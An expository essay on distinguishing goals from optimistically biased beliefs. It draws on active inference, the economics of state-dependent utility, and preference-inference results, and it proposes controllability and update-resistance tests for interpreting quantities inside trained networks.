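# Telling goals from optimistic beliefs in trained networks: the controllability and update-resistance tests

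## How a goal can be stored as a prediction

An agent can believe that a room is warm, or it can want the room to be warm. If the thermometer shows 15 degrees, an agent with the belief should change its mind, while an agent with the goal should heat the room. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because a belief has to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit a goal or a desire. Most theories of action assume that an agent needs both beliefs and goals.

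Active inference, a neuroscience theory built around Karl Friston's work, treats perception, learning and action as one process of probabilistic inference. It represents an agent's goals in the same form as its beliefs, as probability distributions, so an agent that wants to be warm is described as expecting to be warm. An agent that is merely too optimistic about the temperature also expects to be warm, so a goal and an optimistic belief can look the same in this notation.

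A researcher who looks inside a trained neural network may find a quantity that puts a high probability on a good outcome. This quantity could be a biased belief, in which case the network is wrong about something and better data may correct it. It could also be a goal, in which case the network may be quite accurate about the world and will keep acting to bring the outcome about however much it learns.

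### A heater, the weather and a generative model

An agent is in a cold house with one switch, which controls the heater. The room becomes warm with probability 0.8 if the agent turns the heater on, and with probability 0.3 if it leaves the heater off, because sun through the windows may still warm it. Tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.4 whatever the agent does. The agent weights a warm room over a cold one by 4 to 1, and sun over rain by the same ratio.

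| Outcome | Probability, heater on | Probability, heater off | The agent's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4 to 1 over cold |
| Sun tomorrow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 to 1 over rain |

The agent's actions affect the probability of a warm room but not the weather, so only the warm room is a controllable outcome. The table gives the true probabilities. An agent's forecast may differ from them, and the difference is called a tilt. An agent that gives sun a probability of 0.7 has a tilt of 0.3, and because the agent prefers sun, its forecast is an optimistically biased belief.

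What the agent carries in its head is a generative model: a probabilistic account of how states of the world arise, how they change when the agent acts, and what the agent observes as a result. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define it in its simplest form as a joint probability over observations *o* and hidden states *s*, the things the agent cannot observe directly, and split it in two:

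P(o, s) = P(o | s) × P(s).

The prior, P(s), is the probability the agent gives to each state before the observation. The likelihood, P(o | s), is the probability of each observation if that state holds. After the agent observes o, Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each state given that observation: P(s | o) = P(o | s) × P(s) / P(o).

Suppose that somebody else set the heater's switch, out of sight, and that the agent thinks it equally likely to be on or off. The room turns out warm. "On and warm" had probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and "off and warm" had 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so warmth had probability 0.55. The posterior probability that the heater is on is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. The agent can also run the same model forwards to forecast warmth with probability 0.55 before it feels anything. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) calls a model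 generative because it can produce predictions about sensations, in planning or even in dreams. The paper also explains in a footnote that "belief" in this literature means a Bayesian belief, that is, any probability distribution over a variable. The agent does not have to hold it true in the everyday sense, and much of the dispute below depends on this distinction.

### Precision, and the step from wanting to expecting

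The other ingredient is precision, the weight that an agent gives to a prediction or to evidence. Say the agent expects 21 degrees and the thermometer shows 15. If the expectation and the reading both have bell-shaped uncertainty, the posterior estimate is their average, weighted by precision. With equal precision, the estimate is 18 degrees. If the expectation has 99 times the precision of the reading, the estimate is 20.94. A belief so precise that ordinary amounts of evidence barely move it is a stubborn belief. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, stress that precision is zero-sum, so putting more weight on the prediction means putting less on the evidence that could correct it.

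When an agent's expectation and observation disagree, it can revise the expectation, which is perception, or act until the observation changes. The choice depends on precision, the weight the agent gives to each. If an agent expects 21 degrees, reads 15 on the thermometer and gives that reading little weight, it will barely revise its expectation, so it has to turn on the heating to close the gap. In this theory, the goal "I want to be warm" is stored as the prediction "I expect to be warm", with enough precision that the agent acts to make it true.

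Friston and his colleagues apply the scheme to the body. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) gives the example of an organism that keeps expecting adequate glucose levels throughout a famine. The organism forages because it does not give up this false expectation. The theory explains movement the same way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals it would receive from muscles and joints if the arm were already up, and reflexes then move the arm until the signals match the prediction.

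### Optimistic predictions and preferred outcomes

The version of the theory described so far uses one kind of state for everything. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that the literature conflates this version with a quite different one. They write about predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference. In these theories, the brain is a device for reducing the mismatch between its predictions and its input. "Humean" is the philosophers' label for the view that action requires both beliefs and desires and that neither reduces to the other.

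Junker and colleagues call the version described above optimistic predictive processing. The agent optimistically expects good things for itself, such as a full stomach or a body temperature of around 37 degrees, and an environment in which it can have them. Real environments are often cold and short of food, so the agent has to keep misjudging its environment to act well in it. In one early simulation by Friston and two co-authors, the agent first watches the correct sequence of moves without being able to intervene. It gains the power to act only after it has learned to expect that sequence, and it then acts to make its observations match. A well-known use of this version is to explain why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't settle permanently in a dark, quiet room. The agent would keep being surprised there because it expects to be fed and isn't. Klein's well-known objection is that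 a prediction rigid enough to drive action is too rigid for an agent that must learn new values.

The alternative, preference predictive processing, goes back on Junker and colleagues' account to a 2015 paper by Friston and others. Here the agent does not need a false prediction to get it moving. It considers each policy open to it, a policy being a sequence of actions, works out what would probably follow, and compares the result with a separate distribution over the outcomes it prefers. Three tables of numbers do the work:

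- Matrix A holds the likelihoods, the probability of each observation given each hidden state.
- Matrix B, with one table for every action, holds the probability that one hidden state gives way to another.
- Matrix C holds the preferences over outcomes.

The agent's actions enter only through B, and only some of B's entries depend on them. In the maze task of Schwartenbeck and Friston's *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, a move to the left arm changes the subject's location but not the context, which the subject can only learn about. The heater and the weather have the same structure, since the room's entries in B differ between "on" and "off" but the sky's do not.

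To fill in C, the agent's weights have to become probabilities. Sajid and colleagues use the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each outcome's utility and divides by the total. A weighting of 4 to 1 then becomes 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold, and likewise 0.8 for sun and 0.2 for rain. Such a distribution is a preference prior, a goal written as a probability distribution. (The 0.8 for warmth in C happens to equal the heater's 0.8 in B. The number in C expresses how much the agent wants warmth, and the number in B how often the heater delivers it.)

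The agent scores each policy π by its expected free energy G, and lower is better:

G(π) = D[ Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C) ] + expected ambiguity.

Q(o | π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy, and P(o | C) is the preference prior. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. Researchers call this term risk. The ambiguity term penalises policies that lead to states in which observations give little information; an agent that can feel without error whether the room is warm can ignore it. With the heater on, the forecast is 0.8 warm and 0.2 cold, the same as the preference, so risk is 0. With the heater off, the forecast is 0.3 warm and 0.7 cold, and risk is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The agent then chooses each policy with a probability proportional to *e*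 to the power of minus G, so with no extra temperature parameter it turns the heater on with a probability of about 0.64. The preference for sun adds about 0.38 to the risk of both policies, so it doesn't affect the choice.

A better heater, one that warmed the room 95 times in 100, would have a risk of 0.09 and so score slightly worse than the present one. Sajid and colleagues distinguish matching a distribution from maximising a reward, and this agent does the former. Its preferred ratio of warm to cold rooms is 4 to 1, so exceeding that ratio raises the risk. A preference prior is therefore not quite the same as a utility. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) calls a preference spread over several states a soft goal and one that puts nearly all its probability on a single state a hard goal. With a hard goal for warmth, the agent would choose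 the better heater.

Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation of A and B from C with an agent in a world of two colours. In its matrix C, red is a preferred outcome and blue an undesirable one. The agent does not know at first which areas are red and which are blue, but it explores and finds blue everywhere. It correctly updates matrix A to expect blue wherever it goes, while matrix C stays the same. The agent now expects blue and prefers red without contradiction, which Junker and colleagues take to be what having a belief and a desire requires. An optimistic agent could not do this, because it would either keep expecting red and be wrong about its world, or stop expecting red and so stop wanting it.

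The colours are a thought experiment, but people build agents like this. Torresan and colleagues built agents that had to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. The agents learned from experience how actions move them about the grid (matrix B), while the researchers fixed the preference distributions in advance. The agents with hard goals and a preferred square for each step all succeeded in every episode from the eighth on. Torresan and colleagues describe risk as a measure of the contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. Beliefs and preferences are separate in these agents because the programmers designed them that way.

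The difference between what an agent forecasts and what it prefers can be harder to spot in the equations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that the literature uses one symbol, P(o), both for the observations the model predicts and for the observations the agent prefers, although the two distributions usually differ. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) go further and describe active inference as keeping a biased generative model, one that preferentially predicts that the agent's preferences will come true. They contrast it with control as inference, a neighbouring framework that plans by conditioning on success and keeps its model of the environment strictly separate from its goals. Their formula for the value of a plan still has separate terms for the forecast under the plan and the biased distribution,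 and the agent averages the second over the first, even though a biased model sounds like the optimistic version. They count the preferences as part of the model and Junker and colleagues do not, but both describe an agent that can expect blue and prefer red.

### Whether the theory can do without desires

Several of the people who built the theory regard the absence of desires as an achievement. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that on their account there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". They treat the apparent difference as one of precision, which can shift. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths has something like a goal. When she discovers that she is not that good, she revises her expectation, and the same state becomes more like a belief. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation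 of food. Van de Cruys and colleagues also think that appealing to separate desires explains less than it seems to. Saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably is circular, whereas a theory with only predictions has to show how an agent learned its goals and when it will act on them. Clark makes the philosophical case in *Beyond desire?* (2019), where desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs" and a single construct serves as both belief and desire.

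Yon and colleagues reply that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both that her hand is by her side and that she wants it on the mug. If one state represents both, it needs high precision to work as a desire, but precision is zero-sum, so the state stops responding to evidence about where the hand is. This consequence is part of the theory, which assumes that agents give incoming signals less weight while they move. Yon and colleagues object that people monitor their movements as they make them, and correct a reach when something disturbs it. They also cite addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

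Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer this by treating the agent's posterior as a mixture of prior optimism and sensory evidence, in proportions that vary with the situation. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing*, a later paper on the same side, gives feeling a role in setting those proportions. But a mixture may not be enough, as the thermometer example shows. If an agent expects 21 degrees, reads 15 and settles on 18, then 18 is wrong both as a measurement and as a target, and neither of the other numbers can be recovered from it. Yon and colleagues concede that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish belief from desire, but they object to the idea that no level does.

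A third group thinks nothing has to be given up. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer hold that the formalism of expected free energy already contains terms that function as desires, with the direction of fit that folk psychology gives to desires. Junker and colleagues largely agree about the formalism, but add that the preferences must also have their own revision rule, or they will drift towards whatever the agent has come to expect. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston instead equate the agent's preference for a course of action with a belief about what it will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues consider this a loose use of "belief", since the word's Bayesian sense leaves the direction of fit open.

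The position of the theory's founders may have changed. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, state in *Active Inference* that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical division, with posteriors as beliefs and prior preferences as desires. Friston also signed the 2020 letter with Van de Cruys and Clark. This is not clearly a retraction, because seven people wrote the later paper and it concerns models of the preference kind, but the claim that the theory has no room for desires is now hard to attribute to the theory as a whole.

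### Two tests for an unlabelled state

In a simulated agent, anyone can read the preferences from matrix C, because a programmer wrote them there. A trained network has no labelled matrices, so if we find a quantity inside it that favours a good outcome, we have to infer its role from how it behaves. The two versions of the theory suggest what to look for. The heater agent's preference for sun, stored in C, leaves its forecast for tomorrow at 0.4, whereas an optimistic belief about sun would raise that forecast even though the agent has no switch that affects the weather. The agent in the blue world learned to expect blue but still preferred red.

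In the controllability test, an observer checks which of the agent's forecasts a state shifts. A goal should shift forecasts only for outcomes the agent can influence, whereas a biased belief would also shift forecasts for outcomes it can't influence. In the update-resistance test, the observer gives the agent evidence that contradicts the state. The state should persist if it is a goal and give way if it is a belief.

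## Why choices alone cannot tell a belief from a preference

Both tests examine an agent's forecasts. Watching what the agent does would be simpler, and economists have tried since the 1930s to infer beliefs from choices, usually by offering bets. Someone who will risk two dollars to win one dollar if it rains seems to think that rain is at least twice as likely as no rain.

Suppose Ada and Ben both accept that bet, and neither would risk more than two dollars. Ben gives rain a probability of 2/3, and a dollar is worth as much to him in rain as in sun. Ada gives rain a probability of 0.5, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her in rain, because she then has to take a taxi home. Both value ten dollars ten times as much as one. For Ada, a dollar won in rain counts for 0.5 × 2 = 1 and a dollar lost in sun for 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For Ben, the figures are 2/3 and 1/3. The ratio is 2 to 1 for both,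 so they accept and refuse the same bets.

In the standard theory, an agent values a bet *f* by its expected utility:

V(f) = Σ p(s) × u_s(f(s)).

Here p(s) is the probability of state *s*, f(s) is what the bet pays in that state, and u_s is the utility of that payment there. Economists call utility state-dependent when the same payment is worth more in one state than in another. If we replace p with other probabilities q and multiply the utility in each state by p(s)/q(s), each term of the sum becomes q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u_s(f(s)). The q's cancel, so V(f) stays the same for every bet. Setting q to 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for sun turns Ada into Ben. Her two units of utility per dollar in rain become 2 × 0.5/(2/3) = 1.5, and her one unit in sun becomes 1 × 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5, so a dollar is now worth the same to her in rain and sun.

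Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the same swap can turn any belief into a uniform one, if the agent gives every state nonzero probability. Observing more bets does not help tell the two descriptions apart, because both predict the same choice in every bet.

The belief inferred from someone's bets can be very far from their real one. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, adapts an example from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage. An illness has paralysed a man, and his wife privately gives his recovery a probability of 0.1. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She will pay at most $10,000 for it, because a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. An observer who assumed that a dollar was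 worth the same to her in both states would infer from this price that she thinks his recovery 90% likely.

The ambiguity matters to an employer who will extend the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery exceeds 80%. If the employer takes the wife's insurance decision as evidence of that chance, the employer will badly misjudge it. Some theorists still consider the ambiguity harmless, since both descriptions of the wife predict the same purchases. Savage conceded in the letters that the problem was serious, and said he would live with it until something better came along.

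Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't avoid the problem, because a paid forecast is another bet. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster receives a fixed fee minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Ada believes the probability of rain is 0.5, but her best report is 2/3 because she would rather have the larger payment on the day when she needs the taxi.

Only preferences that change what the stakes are worth distort bets in this way. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, notes that adding a fixed amount to the utility of one state, whatever the agent is paid there, changes no choice between bets. Ben might therefore love rain for the sake of his garden and still bet like someone who gives it a 2/3 chance. Ada's need for taxi money does change what the stakes are worth, so it looks like a belief in her bets.

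### Changing the agent's beliefs from outside

Tsakas's 2022 survey sorts the proposed remedies into three methods, each of which involves a change in the agent's beliefs. In the oldest method, the observer changes them. In one version, by Karni and colleagues in 1983, the agent gives its preferences supposing that the states have stated probabilities. In others, the agent chooses supposing that a particular event has happened, or compares a lottery in one state with a lottery in another.

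If an observer asks Ada and Ben to bet as though rain had a probability of 0.5, Ben will risk only one dollar to win one. Ada will still risk two, and since rain and no rain are now equally likely, her 2 to 1 odds must come from what a dollar is worth to her. The observer can go back to her ordinary bets, divide those odds by 2, and recover her real belief of 0.5. Only one pair of beliefs and preferences fits such data, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same under the supposition.

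Tsakas objects that the method is cumbersome because it relies on hypothetical choices. These may not be choices at all. Nobody can make Ada believe 0.5 by asking her to, so an observer who did not know her belief would have to trust her account of what she would do.

### Letting the agent influence the weather

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed the second method in 1961. It applies when the agent can affect which state occurs, which decision theorists call moral hazard. In this example, Ada and Ben each have ten dollars, to keep whatever the weather, and can buy a device that raises the chance of rain by 0.1. Ada's ten dollars are worth 20 units of utility in rain and 10 in sun, so the device raises her expected utility from 15 to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. She would pay up to about 62 cents for it. Ben's ten dollars are worth the same in any weather, so he would pay nothing.

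The swap that turned Ada into Ben no longer works. Her products of probability and utility per dollar in the two states are 1 and 0.5 without the device, and 1.2 and 0.4 with it. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both states, its worth would equal the sum of the two products, because probabilities add up to 1. That sum is 1.5 without the device and 1.6 with it, so switching on the device would have to change how much she values money as well as the chance of rain.

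Baccelli proves in general that if the agent's possible influence yields as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, only one combination of beliefs and utilities fits its choices. With two states, two different probabilities of rain are enough. The proof assumes that utility does not depend on which option the agent takes, and that exerting influence has no disutility for the agent, or the same disutility however the agent does it. Baccelli acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. For example, a person who dislikes operating rain machines would refuse the device for reasons unrelated to how much they value money when it rains.

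The data must include choices that affect the state, and Tsakas adds that the state must still lie in the future, so the method cannot reveal what someone believes about yesterday's weather. Drèze and a co-author thought that beliefs could be separated from state-dependent utilities only if the agent could influence the state. Baccelli disagrees, because the same proof covers some agents who have no influence but do not maximise expected utility. One example is an agent who holds several probability distributions and judges each bet by the least favourable one. For agents who do maximise expected utility, choices between bets on things they cannot affect still do not identify their beliefs.

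Ben's garden complicates the example, because if he loves rain for its own sake, he too will pay for the device, even though his bets show his true belief. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes a design that avoids this problem. The observer controls the device and lets the agent choose between two coin tosses. In the risky toss, heads brings both a ten-dollar prize and the device, and tails brings neither. In the hedging toss, heads brings only the prize and tails brings only the device. Each toss gives the agent the device half the time, so liking rain for its own sake is no reason to prefer either one.

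The tosses differ in whether the prize comes with a higher chance of rain. For Ada, the prize adds 8 units of expected utility in the risky toss and 7.5 in the hedging one, so she takes the risky one. For Ben, it adds the same in both, so he is indifferent. Tsakas proves that preferring the risky toss means the agent's earlier paid report of the chance of rain was too high, and that indifference means it was honest. The observer needs to know that the device makes rain more likely, but not by how much.

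This gives the observer only a direction, not a number, unless the report turns out to be honest. It also doesn't show whether an honest report is accurate. Ben sincerely believes the probability is 2/3, and only a record of the weather can show whether his belief is optimistic. The controllability test also relies on actions that change outcomes, but it compares the agent's forecasts for different actions instead of the prices it would pay.

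### Giving the agent information

The third method goes back to *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) and assumes that information changes what people believe but not what they value. UCLA Economics' summary of this research, *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data*, gives the example of a manager who hires few applicants from a minority group. He may think they are less qualified, or he may dislike working with them. If the company adds a job test, he learns more about each applicant, and his hiring should change differently in the two cases.

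A single signal does not distinguish Ada from Ben, even if everyone knows how reliable it is. Suppose a barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 40% of sunny ones, so a fall doubles the odds of rain. Ada's odds go from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and since a dollar is worth twice as much to her in rain, she will now risk four dollars to win one. Ben's odds go from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, and he will also risk four dollars. If the barometer does not fall, both will risk only two thirds of a dollar. A signal multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before, and the value of money multiplies them again, so the bets don't show how much of the stake comes from belief and how much from the value of money.

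Lu's theorem requires more than this. It needs stochastic choice data, which record how often the agent makes each choice over many occasions. One such record is enough if the observer knows how reliable the agent's signal is. Otherwise, the observer needs two records, from two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. According to Tsakas, the method uses the frequency of each choice as a proxy for the probability the agent assigned to the signal that led to it.

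In the barometer example, someone with a belief of 0.5 expects the barometer to fall on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% of days, while someone with a belief of 2/3 expects about 67%. An observer who sees four-dollar stakes on 60% of days can infer a belief of 0.5 and then attribute the rest of the betting ratio to the value of money.

This method works for Ada if it rains on half of all days, because her belief matches the frequencies. It fails for Ben, who is too optimistic about rain. The barometer falls on 60% of days whoever is betting, so his record will be identical to hers, and the observer will conclude that he believes the chance of rain is 0.5 and needs money for taxis. The method then classifies a biased belief as a preference, which is the mistake an observer of a trained network wants to avoid. Ben might learn from so many rainless days, and the update-resistance test depends on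 whether he does.

Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, raise a similar problem for research on discrimination, where a mistaken belief about a group can look like dislike of it. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) shows that choices recorded together with the states that followed (here, the weather) can reveal incorrect beliefs. But its model assumes that utilities do not vary with the state, so it does not cover Ada's case.

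### Asking about something the agent has no stake in

Tsakas offers a method, related to Lu's, that uses a few forecasts instead of the large record. The observer finds a second uncertain fact, the proxy, that is correlated with the first but that the agent would not care about if it knew the first. For the paralysed husband, the proxy is whether he received an experimental drug or a placebo in a trial that assigned them by a fair coin. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which one he took. Her paid forecasts about the drug, one supposing that he has recovered and one supposing that he has not, are therefore undistorted.

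Suppose she gives a probability of 0.8 that he had the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. She knows that the overall probability that he had the drug is 0.5. Her overall probability of recovery must then be 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. This 0.25 includes the extra chance of recovery she attributes to the drug. The probability that he had the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the probability that he had the placebo is 0.5, so her probability that he would recover without the drug is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

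Tsakas acknowledges that choice data cannot confirm that the wife has no stake in the drug once she knows the outcome, that she would learn nothing about her husband's recovery from knowing he got the placebo, or that she accepts the 50% figure. He argues that the observer can look for a proxy for which these assumptions are plausible, whereas it is absurd to assume that she doesn't care about his recovery.

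### When the agent may also be irrational

The methods so far assume that the agent has consistent beliefs and, in most cases, that it maximises expected utility. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop these assumptions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, which is what the agent does in each situation.

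Their first result is that an agent's policy does not determine how its behaviour divides into a reward function and a planner. An agent that turns on the heater whenever the room is cold may want warmth and plan well. It may also want cold and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would help. Or it may want nothing and simply follow a rule. Without limits on the planner, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, because the policy already specifies what the agent does in them.

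Armstrong and Mindermann's second result shows that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program produces the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. A short addition to it reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given. Another short addition runs the program to obtain the policy and then treats the policy as a rule, with no reward behind it. Both explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. They may even be simpler than the true one, because a correct account of a person has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

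The argument depends on a programming language in which these additions are short, and it places no restrictions on the planner. A critic can object that nobody takes a perfectly perverse heater agent seriously, and that a modest assumption, such as that agents usually get some of what they want, would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can solve the problem, but argue that the observer has to supply them because no amount of behaviour establishes them. An assumption that excludes the perverse agent may also be too weak to settle subtler cases, such as that of Ada and Ben, who both usually get what they want.

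Their theorem takes behaviour as its only data, so it does not apply directly to an observer who also has the agent's forecasts. If Ada has no stake in her answer and says that the probability of rain is 0.5, the observer can divide this out of her betting ratio and find that a dollar is worth twice as much to her in rain. Tsakas shows that, in general, once the belief is known, the choices determine the utilities, apart from a common scale and the fixed amounts that bets never reveal. The observer must then decide whether to trust the forecast, since any reward for accuracy may be worth more to Ada in one state than in the other.

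The other possible source of evidence is the agent's internals. If one quantity in the network tracks the probability of rain and another tracks the value of money when it rains, an observer could change each separately and see what happens to the bets. But a network that learns only to bet well needs only the product of the two. Ada's and Ben's networks could both store 1 and 0.5, and neither would contain a separate belief or preference.

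## The controllability test

An observer who knows an agent's forecasts as well as its choices can look for signs of a goal in the forecasts. The agent in the cold house wants a warm room, so it turns on the heater, and because it knows it will do this, it expects a warm room.

The controllability test rests on three premises:

1. A goal changes an agent's forecasts only by changing what the agent does.
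2. What the agent does changes the probability of controllable outcomes and of no others.
3. A biased belief changes forecasts directly, so it also changes forecasts of outcomes the agent cannot influence.

If all this is true, the simple version of the test is to compare the agent's forecasts for an outcome it can control, like warmth, and one it can't, like sun. If both forecasts are too high, the agent has a biased belief. If only the warmth forecast is too high, it has a goal.

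The premise about actions and controllable outcomes is true by definition, but the other two are open to doubt. If an agent keeps its preferences in a separate matrix C, its goals work only through its actions, because C does not affect what the agent expects a given action to lead to. This fits the philosopher David Lewis's remark, quoted by Junker and colleagues, that "any values can go with any credences." But in optimistic predictive processing, goals are themselves forecasts biased toward preferred outcomes, so an observer using the test would mistake them for biased beliefs. Some training methods also lead agents to expect good luck whenever they aim for a good result.

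The premise about biased beliefs is true of an agent that generally expects good things. But people can also be too optimistic about one thing, such as their own driving, and realistic about another, such as the weather.

### Separating choices from beliefs

The heater agent's forecast of warmth depends on what it expects to do and on what it expects each action to achieve. Let b(a) be the probability that the agent gives to taking action *a*, and q(o | a) its action-conditional forecast, the probability it gives to outcome *o* supposing that it takes that action. Its unconditional forecast is the average of these, weighted by how likely it thinks each action is:

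q(o) = Σ b(a) × q(o | a).

The conditional tilt is the error in an action-conditional forecast, where p(o | a) is the true probability of the outcome after that action:

t(o | a) = q(o | a) − p(o | a).

For the unconditional forecast, the observer needs a different comparison. An agent that always turns on the heater and forecasts warmth at 0.8 makes no error, because its room will be warm eight times in ten. Its forecast is high only compared with that of an outsider who understands the heater but knows nothing about the agent's goal. Such an outsider would give each action a probability of 0.5 and so forecast warmth at 0.55. If r(a) stands for the outsider's probabilities, the unconditional tilt is

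T(o) = q(o) − Σ r(a) × p(o | a).

Adding and subtracting Σ b(a) × p(o | a) splits this into two parts:

T(o) = Σ b(a) × t(o | a) + Σ [b(a) − r(a)] × p(o | a).

The first sum is the belief part, the average error in the agent's beliefs about what its actions achieve. The second is the choice part, which comes from the agent acting differently from one that chooses at random. For an uncontrollable outcome, p(o | a) is the same for every action, and the choice part is zero because b and r both add up to 1. Any unconditional tilt in the sun forecast must therefore come from the agent's beliefs. A tilt in the warmth forecast can come from either part, so the simple test cannot tell them apart.

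Suppose an agent without a goal inflates its odds of every good outcome fourfold. With the heater on, its odds of warmth increase from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. With the heater off, they increase from 3:7 to 12:7, or 0.63. Its odds of sun increase from 2:3 to 8:3, or 0.73.

| Agent | Warm, heater on | Warm, heater off | Warm, no action stated | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, chooses at random | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
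| Accurate, wants warmth and turns the heater on | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Odds inflated fourfold, chooses at random | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The agent with the goal and the agent with inflated odds give almost the same unconditional forecast of warmth, 0.80 and 0.79. The first agent's tilt of 0.25 is entirely the choice part, while the second's tilt of about 0.24 is entirely the belief part. The simple test separates them by their forecasts for sun. The sharper version compares their action-conditional forecasts with the true probabilities. A goal leaves all of these forecasts accurate, whereas a biased belief distorts at least one, so the observer can diagnose the bias from forecasts about the heater without asking about the weather.

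The fourfold inflation could come from the agent's preferences. If the agent multiplied each outcome's probability by its 4 to 1 weighting and rescaled the results to sum to 1, it would get exactly these numbers. In that case, it would be confusing how much it wants an outcome with how likely the outcome is.

The inflated odds would also make the agent less inclined to act on a goal. The heater raises the probability of warmth by 0.5, but this agent thinks the increase is only 0.31, because it believes the room is fairly likely to be warm anyway. If warmth were worth 1 unit to the agent and electricity cost 0.4, it would leave the heater off, while an accurate agent with the same preferences would turn it on.

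Some care is needed with the measurements:

- **The scale matters.** The inflated forecasts have a conditional tilt of 0.14 with the heater on and 0.33 with it off, though the agent multiplied the odds by four in both cases. A probability of 0.8 has less room to rise. An observer who wants to know whether a bias is equally strong for two outcomes should compare odds.
- **The choice part does not measure how much the agent wants something.** The active inference agent whose matrix C favours warmth by 4 to 1 turns on the heater with a probability of only about 0.64. Its unconditional forecast is 0.62 and its tilt is 0.07. If electricity were so expensive that an agent left the heater off, its forecast would be 0.3 and its tilt −0.25, even if it wanted to be warm.
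- **The true probabilities should come from experiments.** If the agent turns on the heater mainly on the coldest days, its rooms may be warm less than eight times in ten with the heater on. An observer who relied on these records would underestimate what the heater does and might call an accurate forecast too high.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent wants warmth and thinks its heater works better than it does. It forecasts warmth at 0.94 with the heater on and 0.3 with it off, and sun at 0.4. In the simple test this looks like a goal, because only warmth, which the agent can control, has a tilt. The sharper test detects both a goal and a false belief. Of the agent's unconditional tilt of 0.39, 0.25 comes from turning on the heater and 0.14 from overrating it.

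The agent's behaviour would not reveal its false belief. It thinks the heater adds 0.64 to the probability of warmth, so it would pay up to 0.64 units for electricity. An agent with accurate beliefs that valued warmth at 1.28 units would pay the same. As with Ada and Ben, an observer has to know the agents' forecasts to tell them apart.

Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, simulated agents that overrate what follows from their actions. The agents learned by trial and error to move through a small maze with two arms. One arm always gave a reward of 0.2. The other was a gamble that gave −0.2 nine times in ten and 0.8 the remaining time, an average of −0.1. Broekens and Baarslag varied how the agents learned the value of each position from what could follow it. Realistic agents averaged over the actions they usually took and the outcomes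 of those actions. Agents that assumed control over outcomes counted only the best outcome that could follow, so they valued the gamble at 0.8.

Broekens and Baarslag ran 5,000 agents in each condition for 5,000 moves. The agents that assumed control over outcomes came to prefer the gamble, and the realistic agents did not. In a milder version, agents gave each outcome extra weight according to its value. If we rescale the weighted probabilities to add up to 1, the odds of winning this gamble rise from 1:9 to about 2.7:9. The gamble then seems worth about 0.03, still less than the certain 0.2, and these agents did not come to prefer it. They did come to prefer gambling when the gap between the frequent loss and the rare win was large enough.

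These agents' learning rule counts the best outcome whatever causes it, so they are not a pure case of exaggerated efficacy. An agent using the same rule for the weather would be certain of sun, and the simple test would detect its optimism. The test would miss the optimism of an agent that overrates only its own heater.

The heater agent wants sun as much as it wants warmth, but it cannot control the weather, and it forecasts a 0.4 probability of sun whatever it does. Its conditional and unconditional tilts are both zero, as they would be if it did not care about the weather, so neither version of the test can detect its wish for sun.

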